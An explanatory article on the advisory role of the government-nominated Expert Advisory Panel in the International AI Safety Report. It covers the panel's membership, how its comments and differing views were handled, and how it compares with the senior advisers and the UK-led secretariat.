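# The Advisory Role of the Expert Advisory Panel in the International AI Safety Report

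## The report and its government-nominated panel

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The contributors summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the Report from the start.

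Bengio and the researchers he appoints write the Report. Around thirty governments each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel), as do the European Union (EU), the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Panel members advise Bengio on what the Report should cover and comment on drafts, but neither they nor their governments approve the text.

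### The Bletchley mandate

The Report originated at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 1 November the attending countries issued the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", then the usual term for the most capable systems. The next day the summit's chair issued a statement with a concrete plan. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries had agreed to support an international, independent report on the subject, and the UK, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair it.

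That statement covers the Panel in a single sentence. The Panel was to advise on the Report and consist of "representatives from countries attending the Summit and other partner countries". The UK also promised to provide a secretariat and that the first publication would come out before the next summit.

At the beginning, about thirty governments agreed to support the project. One of them also commissioned it and supplied staff, and that government still owns the copyright in the 2026 edition.

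Three months later, on 1 February 2024, the UK government announced the first 32 Panel members in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. It also renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, a title it kept until the first full edition, which introduced the present name. The government cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, as an inspiration for the Report's guiding principles. It published the rules the same day in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 short numbered paragraphs subtitled "principles and procedures". According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio and the Panel agreed these rules, so the Panel had some say over its own terms of reference.

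### The other bodies

The rules set up four roles besides the Panel. The Chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the Report, including the final decision on its wording. He appoints a writing group of researchers to draft the text. The 2026 edition also has lead writers, chapter leads and core writers, and the term "writing team" covers all of these groups. The Chair also appoints senior advisers, leading researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, to advise the writers and review drafts. The secretariat runs the process, with some staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, and some at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

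By the time the first full edition came out, the UK government had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home for the Report. A year later, the Institute was still running the secretariat with Mila.

### The editions so far

The report has had two full editions, with an interim version before the first and two short updates between them. The organisers timed the interim version and both full editions for international AI summits. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was prepared for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and had 96.

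Bengio says the "Key Updates" were introduced because a yearly publication soon looked too slow. They are shorter reports on whatever has changed most since the last full edition. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025 and covers new capabilities and what they mean for several risks. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November and covers technical safeguards and risk management.

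Bengio's office announced the second and most recent full edition on 3 February 2026, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), ahead of the summit in India that month. It has more contributors than the first edition and a narrower subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

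| Edition | Date | Contributing experts | Who nominated the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | no total given | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | no total given | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Second full report | February 2026 | over 100 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |

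The expert totals given for the report include people who did not write it. The 96 people behind the January 2025 edition include all 33 members of the Panel, who commented on the text but did not draft it, and 32 senior advisers. Fewer than a third of the 96 belonged to the writing group. At the top of its page for that edition, the UK government described the report as "written by 100 AI experts", but further down it explained more accurately that a group of academics wrote it with guidance from others.

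### Who sits on the Panel

The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, but the nominating governments and organisations choose the Panel's members. Under the UK government's rules, each nation puts forward its own nominee, and the secretariat works with the nations to assemble the Panel.

The sources describe the eligible countries slightly differently. The 2023 statement refers to countries attending the summit and other partners, the rules to countries "present", and the press release to countries "invited". The first Panel had nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but the UK government's list of those represented at Bletchley has only 29 countries plus the EU. The country missing from that list is New Zealand, which has had a seat on the Panel since the beginning.

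The interim report of May 2024 listed no OECD nominee on the Panel. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 listed Jerry Sheehan, director of the OECD's science and technology directorate, as a member. His addition brought the Panel to 33 members.

The rules call for a review of the Panel's membership after each summit. The timing of the known changes is consistent with this. The OECD joined at some point after the Seoul summit, and the UK government published a revised list in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit. Between January and July 2025, the Kenyan, Emirati, American and OECD seats passed to new people, and the Australian and Philippine seats fell vacant. This doesn't prove that anyone conducted a formal review, since people also change jobs. The organisational rules formally apply only to the interim report and the first full edition, and the UK was meant to review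 and update them before any further reports. However, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the Panel last updated in July 2025, mentions the upcoming second edition and still presents the original rules as current.

The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, is the best guide to what sort of people governments choose, because it gives job titles. It names people for 31 of the 33 seats. The UK and Singapore nominated serving officials. Chris Johnson is chief scientific adviser in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Denise Wong is an assistant chief executive at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Japan and Mexico nominated people from the private sector. Hiroaki Kitano is chief technology officer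 of Sony Group, and José Ramón López Portillo is managing director of the company LobsterTel.

Officials are the largest group. Judging by titles, about 17 of the 31 worked for a ministry, a government agency or an intergovernmental organisation. A few others are hard to place, such as the head of a national research centre or a member of a state advisory council. Titles are only a rough guide. Andrea Monti, Italy's nominee throughout, appears with a university affiliation in the interim report and as a legal expert for a government undersecretary in the next edition.

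The most recent Panel membership is in the February 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the nominating bodies as 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States is no longer among the countries named. The author list has no labels, but it includes an alphabetical block of 32 names that is almost certainly the Panel. Twenty-eight of them were already on the July list. The four newcomers are Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas, Aoife McLysaght and Liming Zhu. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) identifies Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's member. The other three presumably hold the only remaining seats, those of France, Ireland and the Philippines.

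The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a separate body with a similar name. It is easy to confuse the two because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The United Nations explains that the panel's 40 members answered an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, the Secretary-General recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country has its own seat to fill, as each one does on the Panel that advises on the Report.

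### Nominees and spokespeople

What does it mean, then, that a government nominated someone? At a minimum, that it thought this person a suitable adviser. It does not follow that the person speaks for the government, or that a comment from the Japanese member, say, is the position of Japan. Kitano works for Sony. It would be strange to treat a company executive's remarks on a draft chapter as Japanese foreign policy, and nothing in the rules asks anyone to. They do not require members to clear their comments with the nominating government or to act on its instructions. (They do not forbid it either.)

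One of the Panel's listed tasks is to take the report's findings to members' governments, rather than to give the writers those governments' views. The UK government expects members to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

Still, the official language can easily be read the other way. The 2023 statement and the 2024 rules both call Panel members "representatives", and the Australian government calls Zhu "Australia's representative". In the February 2024 press release, Bengio went further, saying of the report that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". That was an overstatement, because the rules published with it had the Panel comment on drafts and left the drafting to others.

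The distinction is also less clear for some members than for others. It is clearer for a professor of computer science than for a government lawyer such as Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, who was the American nominee in July 2025. When a government lawyer comments on a draft, it is fair to wonder whether colleagues have seen the comments first. The published lists don't show whether they have, and this probably varies by country.

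Ciarán Seoighe, deputy chief executive of the state research funder Research Ireland, was Ireland's nominee for the interim report and the first full edition. Official lists present him as Ireland's expert, but in an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he described his role as that of a conduit between the Report and the people in Ireland who work on AI. He named three of them, at University College Cork, University College Dublin and Dublin City University. On that account, the Irish seat represented a national community of researchers rather than Seoighe's private opinion or, as far as the interview shows, the position of Irish ministers.

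## How panel members' comments were handled

Panel members may bring their own comments or, like Seoighe, collect them from colleagues in their home country. In both cases, the UK government's February 2024 rules give the Chair, Bengio, final authority over the scope of the Report, the composition of the writing group, and the content, including the wording of the final version. The Panel advises him but has no vote.

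### From comment to final text

Suppose a member thinks a draft chapter overstates the evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks. The rules provide for the following steps:

1. The member can advise Bengio on scope, for instance by arguing that the topic deserves less space.
2. The Panel gives feedback on drafts in meetings that Bengio chairs. It should meet at least twice for each report.
3. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits that follow from them.
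4. If members disagree about the chapter, Bengio and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus.
5. If that fails, Bengio decides.
6. The Panel receives a near-final version. A member who still disagrees can ask for a "differing view" to appear in the Report, as a footnote or in an appendix.

A differing view comes after Bengio has made his decision, so it does not change the text it objects to. It is the only thing the rules let a member get without his agreement. It may also give members some leverage earlier, since a Chair who wants broad support would presumably rather fix a sentence than print a footnote in which a government's nominee objects to it. This is a guess about incentives, and the participants have not described it happening.

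The rules don't define consensus or set a threshold for it, so an objection from one panel member has the same formal standing as an objection from fifteen. They also don't require Bengio to answer comments in writing, explain why he rejected one, or publish any of them.

A member whose objection reflects a real dispute among researchers has a better option than a footnote, because the rules also require the writers to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". If experts are divided over the cyberattack evidence, the member can argue that the chapter itself should describe the division without naming anyone.

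It is unclear how much say the Panel had in these procedures. The UK government states that Bengio and the Panel agreed them. But *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, states that the UK established them "unilaterally" and gave the Chair "full editorial control". Some of the paper's authors knew the process well. Kwan Yee Ng had been in the interim report's writing group, and Claire Dennis later joined the secretariat. The paper cautions, however, that its authors do not all agree with every point. Both accounts could be true, since the Panel members may have accepted a British draft. The government published the rules on the day it announced the first members, which left little time for negotiation.

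### The Irish objections of 2024

The interim report of May 2024 has a page headed "Differing views", where Bengio explains that he and the secretariat had worked towards consensus, shared a near-final version with the Panel and let members note any remaining differences. Seoighe was the only one of the 32 members to do so, and both entries on the page are Seoighe's.

In his first entry, he called the interim report's tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as undetermined, but worried that its language could still leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

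In the second entry, Seoighe asked for two things in future editions. The first was an assessment of how generative AI affects society in areas such as the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, including the range of regulatory approaches that might reduce the risks, alongside technical solutions. The second was coverage of human rights assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it. He called their absence a "significant omission".

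In the two entries, Seoighe objected to emphasis and to what was missing, but did not dispute any finding. The entries are in reported form ("Noted concern that...", "Requested that..."), so someone probably summarised his comments instead of printing his own text.

The request about regulation fits what Seoighe had said before the interim report came out. In the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he promised a "broad" sweep of guidance for policymakers on future regulation. This was ambitious for a document that could not make policy recommendations. Describing the regulatory options would not have broken that rule, but it would have shifted the Report's focus away from technical methods. By January 2025 he was telling Silicon Republic that the Report was not meant to be a policy document and did not prescribe what policymakers should do.

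In a note just before the page of differing views, Bengio gave his own list of possible improvements for the next edition. He wanted more on the "AI divide" between countries and on the environment, and he invited evidence from companies and civil society. His list does not include human rights assessments, education or a change of tone, but he offered it only as examples and wanted the contributing experts to choose the priorities together.

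### What later editions did about them

Some changes in tone went in the direction Seoighe wanted. The interim report already stated that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and his co-authors made this a headline finding, "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future". They added that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", which is close to Seoighe's complaint. A new passage near the front also states that AI is helpful most of the time, in most applications.

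Other changes point the opposite way. The interim report's list of highlights opened with the benefits of AI, such as greater wellbeing and prosperity. The January 2025 list opens with the growth in capabilities, and "The stakes are high" now appears twice in one paragraph. A reader who found the interim version gloomy might well have felt the same about its successor. The 2026 edition has a paragraph on benefits in its executive summary, but it too is a report about risks. Bengio and his co-authors do not attribute any of these changes to Seoighe, so they might have made them anyway.

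The request on societal impacts had less visible effect. The interim report already had sections on disinformation, bias, jobs, privacy and several other social questions, and the January 2025 edition has much the same sections. Neither contents page has a heading for education or democratic processes, although the sections on manipulating public opinion cover some of this material. On regulation, Bengio and his co-authors again declined to discuss how different approaches might affect the speed of AI development.

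Seoighe was satisfied with how the report handled human rights. He told Silicon Republic that Ireland had flagged objections in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK", presumably the secretariat, which coordinated the edits, had addressed them in later versions. But he now described a more modest goal. In 2024 he had asked for coverage of human rights assessments and their role in preventing harm. In the interview he said the Irish side "just wanted to make sure" that the text referred to the impact on individuals and their rights. The contents page of the January 2025 report has no heading on rights or rights assessments. His interview is good evidence that the writers responded to Ireland's objections, but weaker evidence that they did everything he had originally asked for.

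Seoighe said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist and one of the Irish academics he had consulted, joined the core writing group. The list of contributors has her as a senior adviser, a role she did not hold for the interim report. Either way, she was now advising the writers directly rather than through the Irish seat.

A year later, the new scope partly reversed this. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Bletchley Declaration covered human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but they describe their work as a complement to other assessments that deal with these concerns, including the UN panel's. The topic on which Ireland had pressed hardest was now largely left to those assessments. The 2026 edition drops the separate sections on bias and privacy, but it adds one on risks to human autonomy and another on societal resilience.

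His case is the best available evidence of what one member's comment could achieve. He got his disagreement into print and, by his own account, changes to the next edition. He could not make those changes permanent, because Bengio has the final say on each edition's scope.

### Silence in the later editions

The contents pages of the January 2025 and February 2026 editions list no section for differing views, but this does not mean that everyone agreed. The rules allow differing views in footnotes as well as in an appendix, and a contents page would not show footnotes. A member might also have won the argument during drafting, dropped it, or preferred not to object in public. In January 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", without saying who disagreed about what.

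The United States is absent from the 2026 list of nominating countries. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026), a blog post relaying an article in TIME, reports Bengio as saying that the country gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. A country could evidently comment and then leave without its reasons appearing under a separate heading.

Confidentiality may help explain why so little is public. AI Forum New Zealand, one of the outside organisations that reviewed the 2025 edition, describes the work as confidential. It set up a special subcommittee to handle the review and later published the main themes of its response, including the effects of AI on Māori and other indigenous peoples. If Panel members worked under similar terms, only they, the secretariat and the writers would have seen most of their comments.

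### How practice compares with the rules

The process for the interim report seems to have followed the rules fairly closely. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the Panel for "initially shaping the report's scope and later providing feedback on the full draft" and credited its members with making the text broader and stronger. The page of differing views also fits the last step of the procedure. The interim report came out less than four months after the government announced the Panel, and Bengio acknowledged that the short timetable had forced "several difficult procedural decisions", which he did not list.

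Bengio wrote that he had excluded private-sector representatives from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Governments chose the Panel, however, so the exclusion evidently did not extend to its members. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a review with more participants. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society reviewed a consolidated draft. The acknowledgements list 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers and the Chair considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate", so they decided which comments to adopt.

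That description applies equally to a government's nominee and to a reviewer from Microsoft. It contains nothing about seeking consensus within the Panel, a near-final version or differing views. The description is only a few lines long, so these steps may have continued unmentioned. If they stopped, Panel members lost the main procedural privileges that distinguished their comments from everyone else's.

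The rules formally cover only the first two publications, so they don't settle whether the same procedures applied to later ones. The UK government's page for the rules lists no revision since their publication in February 2024, and its only logged update is a new membership list in July 2025. The page still states that the Report can include dissenting views. The old procedures most likely carried on by default, but this is an inference from a web page.

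### "Technical feedback only"

On its contributor page, the January 2025 edition explained only who nominated the Panel. The first Key Update, in October 2025, states there that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The second Key Update and the 2026 edition use the same wording.

The phrase is not defined. A narrow reading would rule out much of what the Panel had done before. Seoighe's complaint about tone and his request for a discussion of regulation were not technical in any ordinary sense. Advice on scope is also hard to count as technical, because whether to cover copyright, for example, is largely a question of priorities.

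A looser reading is more plausible. The sentence before the phrase describes the Panel as advising the Chair "on the content of the Report", with no restriction, and the sentence after it is about policy. This suggests that "technical" mainly means "not political", and that members helped with the substance without endorsing a policy. If so, the phrase is a disclaimer about what their participation implies, and readers can infer little from it about which comments the writers would accept.

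The Panel's part in the decision to narrow the 2026 edition to emerging risks is not entirely clear. Bengio writes in the foreword that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but he does not say with whom. In 2024 he expressly credited the Panel with helping to shape the scope.

### Who had "full discretion"

The 2024 rules give one person the final decision on content, but the editions describe a more collective arrangement. The interim report and the January 2025 edition both state that, led by the Chair, the experts "writing this report collectively had full discretion over its content". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues attribute this discretion to "the independent writing team" under his leadership.

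These statements are compatible as long as Bengio and his writers agree. He can leave the text to the team and still have the authority to settle disputes. If they disagreed, the rules would favour him, and every edition states that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. The January 2025 edition shows his separate position. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model after the writing period ended on 5 December 2024, and Bengio added a note under his title as Chair telling readers to interpret the risk assessments with those results in mind.

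Panel members are not part of the writing team, so they have none of this discretion. The abstract of the 2026 edition on Bengio's website obscures this. Bengio and colleagues describe the Panel, then mention more than 100 contributing experts, and then write that "these independent experts collectively had full discretion". Taken literally, that includes the Panel and the serving officials on it. The wording in the edition itself is more specific and matches the rules better, so the abstract is probably just loosely edited. It could still mislead someone who reads no further into thinking that government nominees shared control of the text.

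The UK government made the opposite error on its page for the January 2025 edition, where it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is defensible if "influence" means control, but wrong in the ordinary sense of the word. The same page mentions valuable input from industry leaders, and Seoighe, who worked for a state research funder, described changes that followed Irish objections. The claim also understates the role of the Panel, whose purpose was to influence the content through advice.

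### Promoting the findings

After publication, the Panel's task is to promote the findings in their home countries. This task appears in the UK government's notice listing the members, not in the 2024 rules. The notice does not specify how members should do it or whether anyone checks that they do.

Members who disagreed with the text are not exempt from promoting the report. Seoighe recorded his objections in May 2024. The following January, he explained the first full edition to Irish readers and defended its focus on risk: "The focus was really to go and say, ‘well, what can go wrong?’" Sometimes a government promotes the report itself. The Australian government has a page that summarises the 2026 edition, though it is unclear whether Liming Zhu, its Panel member, helped prepare the page.

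## How the panel differs from the senior advisers and the secretariat

The Panel, the senior advisers and the secretariat all advise on the Report without writing it. The table compares them using the UK government's 2024 rules and, for anything those rules don't cover, the descriptions in the published editions.

| | Panel | Senior advisers | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN | The Chair | The UK government and Mila |
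| Whom do they advise? | The Chair | The writing group | The Chair |
| When do they see the text? | In draft, and again when it is nearly final | During drafting in 2024, as a consolidated draft in 2026 | Throughout |
| What may they change? | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing on their own authority, but they coordinate the edits |
| Can they record dissent? | Yes | The rules give them no such right | The rules give them no such right |

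The Panel has the strongest formal position, because only its members can have a differing view printed. But the senior advisers and the secretariat have generally worked more closely with the writers.

The organisations behind the secretariat have sometimes confused these roles in public. On its page for the interim report, the UK government wrote that the Panel had overseen the work, though its own rules assign that job to the Chair. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes all 96 experts behind the January 2025 edition as nominees of countries and international bodies, but only the Panel members were nominated that way.

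### The senior advisers

The rules cover the senior advisers and the writers under the same heading. The advisers' task is to give the writing group "direction, advice, and support", and both groups are to share credit as contributors. "Direction" is a stronger word than any the rules use for the Panel, although nothing obliges the writers to follow the advisers' direction.

In the interim report, Bengio counted the senior advisers as part of his team, thanking "my dedicated team of writers and senior advisers" for producing the text and the Panel for commenting on it. He also said he had restricted input to the writers, the senior advisers and whatever outside expertise particular sections needed. He left out the Panel even though its members had commented on the full draft, so he probably meant people who supplied material, not everyone who reviewed it.

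By 2026 the advisers seem to have been less involved in the writing. Bengio and colleagues say the advisers reviewed the consolidated draft, which also went to the Panel, companies and civil society groups. A professor invited by Bengio and an official nominated by a government therefore commented on the same document at the same stage. Individual advisers may still have talked to the writers earlier.

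The rules don't explain why advisers have no right to a differing view. Perhaps the government thought advisers didn't need one, since an academic who dislikes the text can resign or publish a rebuttal. A country, however, may want proof that its nominee objected to a passage.

Bengio can also change the list of senior advisers as he likes, while each nominating country fills its own single seat on the Panel. He had 26 senior advisers for the interim report, 32 for the January 2025 edition and 24 for the 2026 edition. Sixteen of the original 26 were still advisers for the 2026 edition. Eight of the 24 advisers in 2026 were at American universities or research institutes, although the United States no longer had a nominee on the Panel. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have Panel seats, but none of the advisers' institutions is in either country.

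When the interim report came out, Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that its senior advisers had "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". Their public positions support this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Geoffrey Hinton, who became a senior adviser for the January 2025 edition, both signed a 2023 statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, an adviser since the interim report, takes the opposing view. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that fear of runaway superintelligence is a poor basis for policy. Kapoor was in the writing group for both full editions. The economist Daron Acemoglu, another adviser, has written mostly about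 how AI affects jobs and inequality.

This is a broader range than Bengio, who also signed the 2023 statement, would have got as Chair by inviting only people who agreed with him. But the breadth depends on his willingness to invite critics, and a list of names does not show how much of their advice the writers took. If Narayanan lost an argument over a chapter on loss of control, he could not ask for a footnote, and readers would learn of his objection only if the writers presented it as a dispute within the field.

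### Advisers who changed jobs

The interim report's contributor list has notes beside two senior advisers, who both contributed before taking up new roles. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went on to the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, went on to Meta. The notes fit the rules' principle that reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. Readers can see from them that Christiano was not advising as a US government employee, or Fung as an employee of a company that develops AI.

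Saif Khan, the American Panel member at the time, worked for the US Department of Commerce, which also included the US AI Safety Institute. A job in that department was a good qualification for the Panel, but a senior adviser who held one needed an explanatory note beside their name.

However, there does not seem to have been a strict ban on advisers with government jobs. David Dalrymple, who advised on the same report, worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the British state set up and pays for, and his entry has no such note.

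The January 2025 edition omits Christiano but still lists Fung, with the same note, and Olubayo Adekanmbi, who had since moved to a company called EqualyzAI. If Fung had left by May 2024, as the first note suggests, her advice went into the interim text that the January edition built on. The January edition still counts her among its 96 experts. Neither Fung nor Adekanmbi appears in the Key Updates of late 2025.

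The 2026 edition has another category, "Advisers to the Chair", with two members: Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the previous edition, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead. They advised during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team. Decisions about scope were presumably made during planning, so the Panel was probably competing with them for Bengio's attention on that subject.

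### Companies and civil society

Bengio excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, but only for the interim report. In his closing note, he pointed out that companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had published research on risk that the report cited. The UK government said in its press release that the next edition would draw on evidence from industry and civil society.

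For the January 2025 edition, the organisers listed 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations as reviewers. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as well as Meta, which Fung had joined after contributing to the text. The 2026 edition lists more companies and more civil society organisations, including OpenAI for the first time but no longer Zhipu. It also names about 70 people as informal reviewers.

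The conflict of interest persisted from 2024 to 2025. The organisers dealt with it by publishing the reviewers' names and letting the writers decide which comments to accept. The 2024 rules do not mention outside reviewers, so a company that sends comments has no guaranteed meeting with Bengio and no right to see a near-final version or record dissent.

Some civil society groups that reviewed the 2026 edition also employ people who worked on the text. SaferAI employs Malcolm Murray, one of the chapter leads, and the Centre for the Governance of AI employs Sam Manning, who was in the writing group. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that such an organisation may have had a colleague present when the writers discussed its comments.

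### The secretariat

The secretariat assembles and convenes the Panel, processes its comments, and handles the recruitment of writers. Under the rules, it should also meet Bengio regularly, advise him on which writers to choose and how to make the text suitable for policymakers, and help him with all his other duties, but it does not make the decisions on any of these matters.

Work like this can still influence the report. Suppose twenty Panel members send comments on a chapter and the writers have a week to respond. Someone has to combine the comments into one list, merging similar points and deciding which are quick edits and which are disagreements that Bengio needs to settle. "This section is wrong" can easily become "consider adding nuance" without anyone intending it, and the writers may then respond to the milder version.

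The secretariat could also influence the Report through recruitment. Bengio has the last word on who writes the Report, but he can only appoint people he knows about, and the secretariat can suggest names. Advice on suitability for policymakers can also affect content as well as style, because making a text useful to a minister involves deciding what to put first and what to leave out.

The Panel should meet at least twice for each report, while the secretariat is in regular contact with the Chair. The secretariat's staff also accumulate experience of the process. Three of the eight British staff named in January 2025 were still listed in February 2026, and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila has been listed since the interim report.

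It is much harder to tell whether the secretariat has used this influence to change the report's substance. The clearest sign of its involvement is Seoighe's remark that "the team in the UK" had addressed Irish objections. This suggests that the staff did more than forward emails, but one would expect that of people whose job was to coordinate edits. Another possible sign is in the foreword to the January 2025 edition, where Bengio mentions restructuring the report to make it more relevant to policymakers. The secretariat was supposed to advise him on policy relevance, but he credits the change to the contributing experts.

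Neither example shows the secretariat pushing the text in a direction the writers didn't want. Official documents are unlikely to show this, since the people who wrote them had good reason to present the process as orderly. A log of comments and edits, or candid accounts from former writers, would be better evidence.

The secretariat's location matters because both of its employers have ties to the Report. Bengio founded Mila, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the government that commissioned the Report. The UK institute employs nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, and Mila employs the other five.

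### The UK's several positions

Most governments involved in the Report have only one formal role, nominating a Panel member. The UK also commissioned Bengio, published the rules, hosts most of the secretariat and owns the copyright.

Copyright is probably the least important of these. The government publishes each edition under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. Owning the copyright therefore gives the government little control over the Report after publication, and before publication the rules leave the wording to Bengio.

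Britain's seat on the Panel would be unremarkable on its own, but it is more awkward because the secretariat is in the British government's AI Security Institute. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, held the seat for the interim report. By January 2025 it had passed to Chris Johnson of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Institute is part of that department, so staff from Johnson's own ministry collate his comments and those of the other members.

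In the interim report, the secretariat thanked five British organisations, including its own host, the UK AI Safety Institute, for their support, comments and feedback. Bengio does not say what the institute's comments were about or whether they changed anything.

The UK's role in commissioning the report may matter most, because a government with so much say over who is Chair has less need to argue about individual sentences. The rules don't specify who appoints the Chair or who could replace him, but the UK chose Bengio, and the UK government announced on its page for the January 2025 edition that he would stay on for 2025.

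In his forewords to the interim report and the January 2025 edition, however, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK government had agreed that "the scientists writing this report should have complete independence". He was well placed to know whether the government kept its word, and he repeated the statement after more than a year of working with the government, knowing that his reputation would suffer if it turned out to be false.

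The promise covers only the scientists who write the Report, not the secretariat's staff. It would not stop a British official from commenting on a draft or the secretariat from suggesting a writer. Bengio does not give the terms of the agreement or say what would happen if the government broke it. His 2026 foreword does not repeat the statement, but that edition still describes the writing team as independent, so the omission is weak evidence that anything changed.

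The UK has disclosed its roles in the rules and the front matter, but Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* makes a criticism of the UN's separate AI panel that also applies here: "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". The Report's main safeguards are Bengio's final say over the text and the government's promise to respect it. The UK has said it intends to move the secretariat to an international home eventually, which would add another safeguard by separating the government that commissioned the Report from the staff who handle other governments' comments.

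## What governments did and did not endorse

Independent scientists decide the report's wording, so governments remain free to disagree with it. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support producing a report, and about thirty governments then each supplied an adviser. No edition contains a statement that any government agrees with the text. Each full edition carries a disclaimer on this point, though its wording has changed over time.

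### The disclaimers

Bengio's interim report and the January 2025 edition, which the UK government published, have the same disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any particular writer or adviser, or the governments that supported its development.

The sentence is odd if taken literally, because Bengio had the final say over the text and wrote a foreword praising it, so presumably much of it did represent his views. It makes more sense as a rule against quoting, say, a paragraph on cyberattacks as the position of Bengio or Japan, who may or may not agree with it.

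By November 2025 the phrase had been softened to "does not necessarily represent", the wording used in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and kept in the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues, 2026). The new wording is more accurate, because it allows that some governments may share the views in the text while warning readers not to assume so. The change is not evidence that governments had moved closer to the Report. The Report gives no reason for it, and "not necessarily" is so common in disclaimers that someone may simply have tidied the sentence.

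In both versions, the disclaimer mentions "the governments that have supported its development", so it confirms one kind of government support, for producing the Report.

The other relevant sentence, that neither the Report nor the Panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach", first appeared in October 2025, next to the note that the Panel gave technical feedback only. It covers only policy, so it leaves open whether Panel members accept the Report's findings. For example, the 2026 edition finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. A Panel member whose government opposes mandatory testing can accept that finding without supporting any law, and she can cite the sentence if anyone claims otherwise.

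The first two editions came a little closer to a joint statement. The contributors wrote, as "we", that they disagreed on several questions but considered the work "essential". Panel members, including serving officials, count as contributors, so the statement was also made in their names. But it praises the project as a whole, and a member could agree with it while disliking many of the chapters. The equivalent page of the 2026 edition has no such passage.

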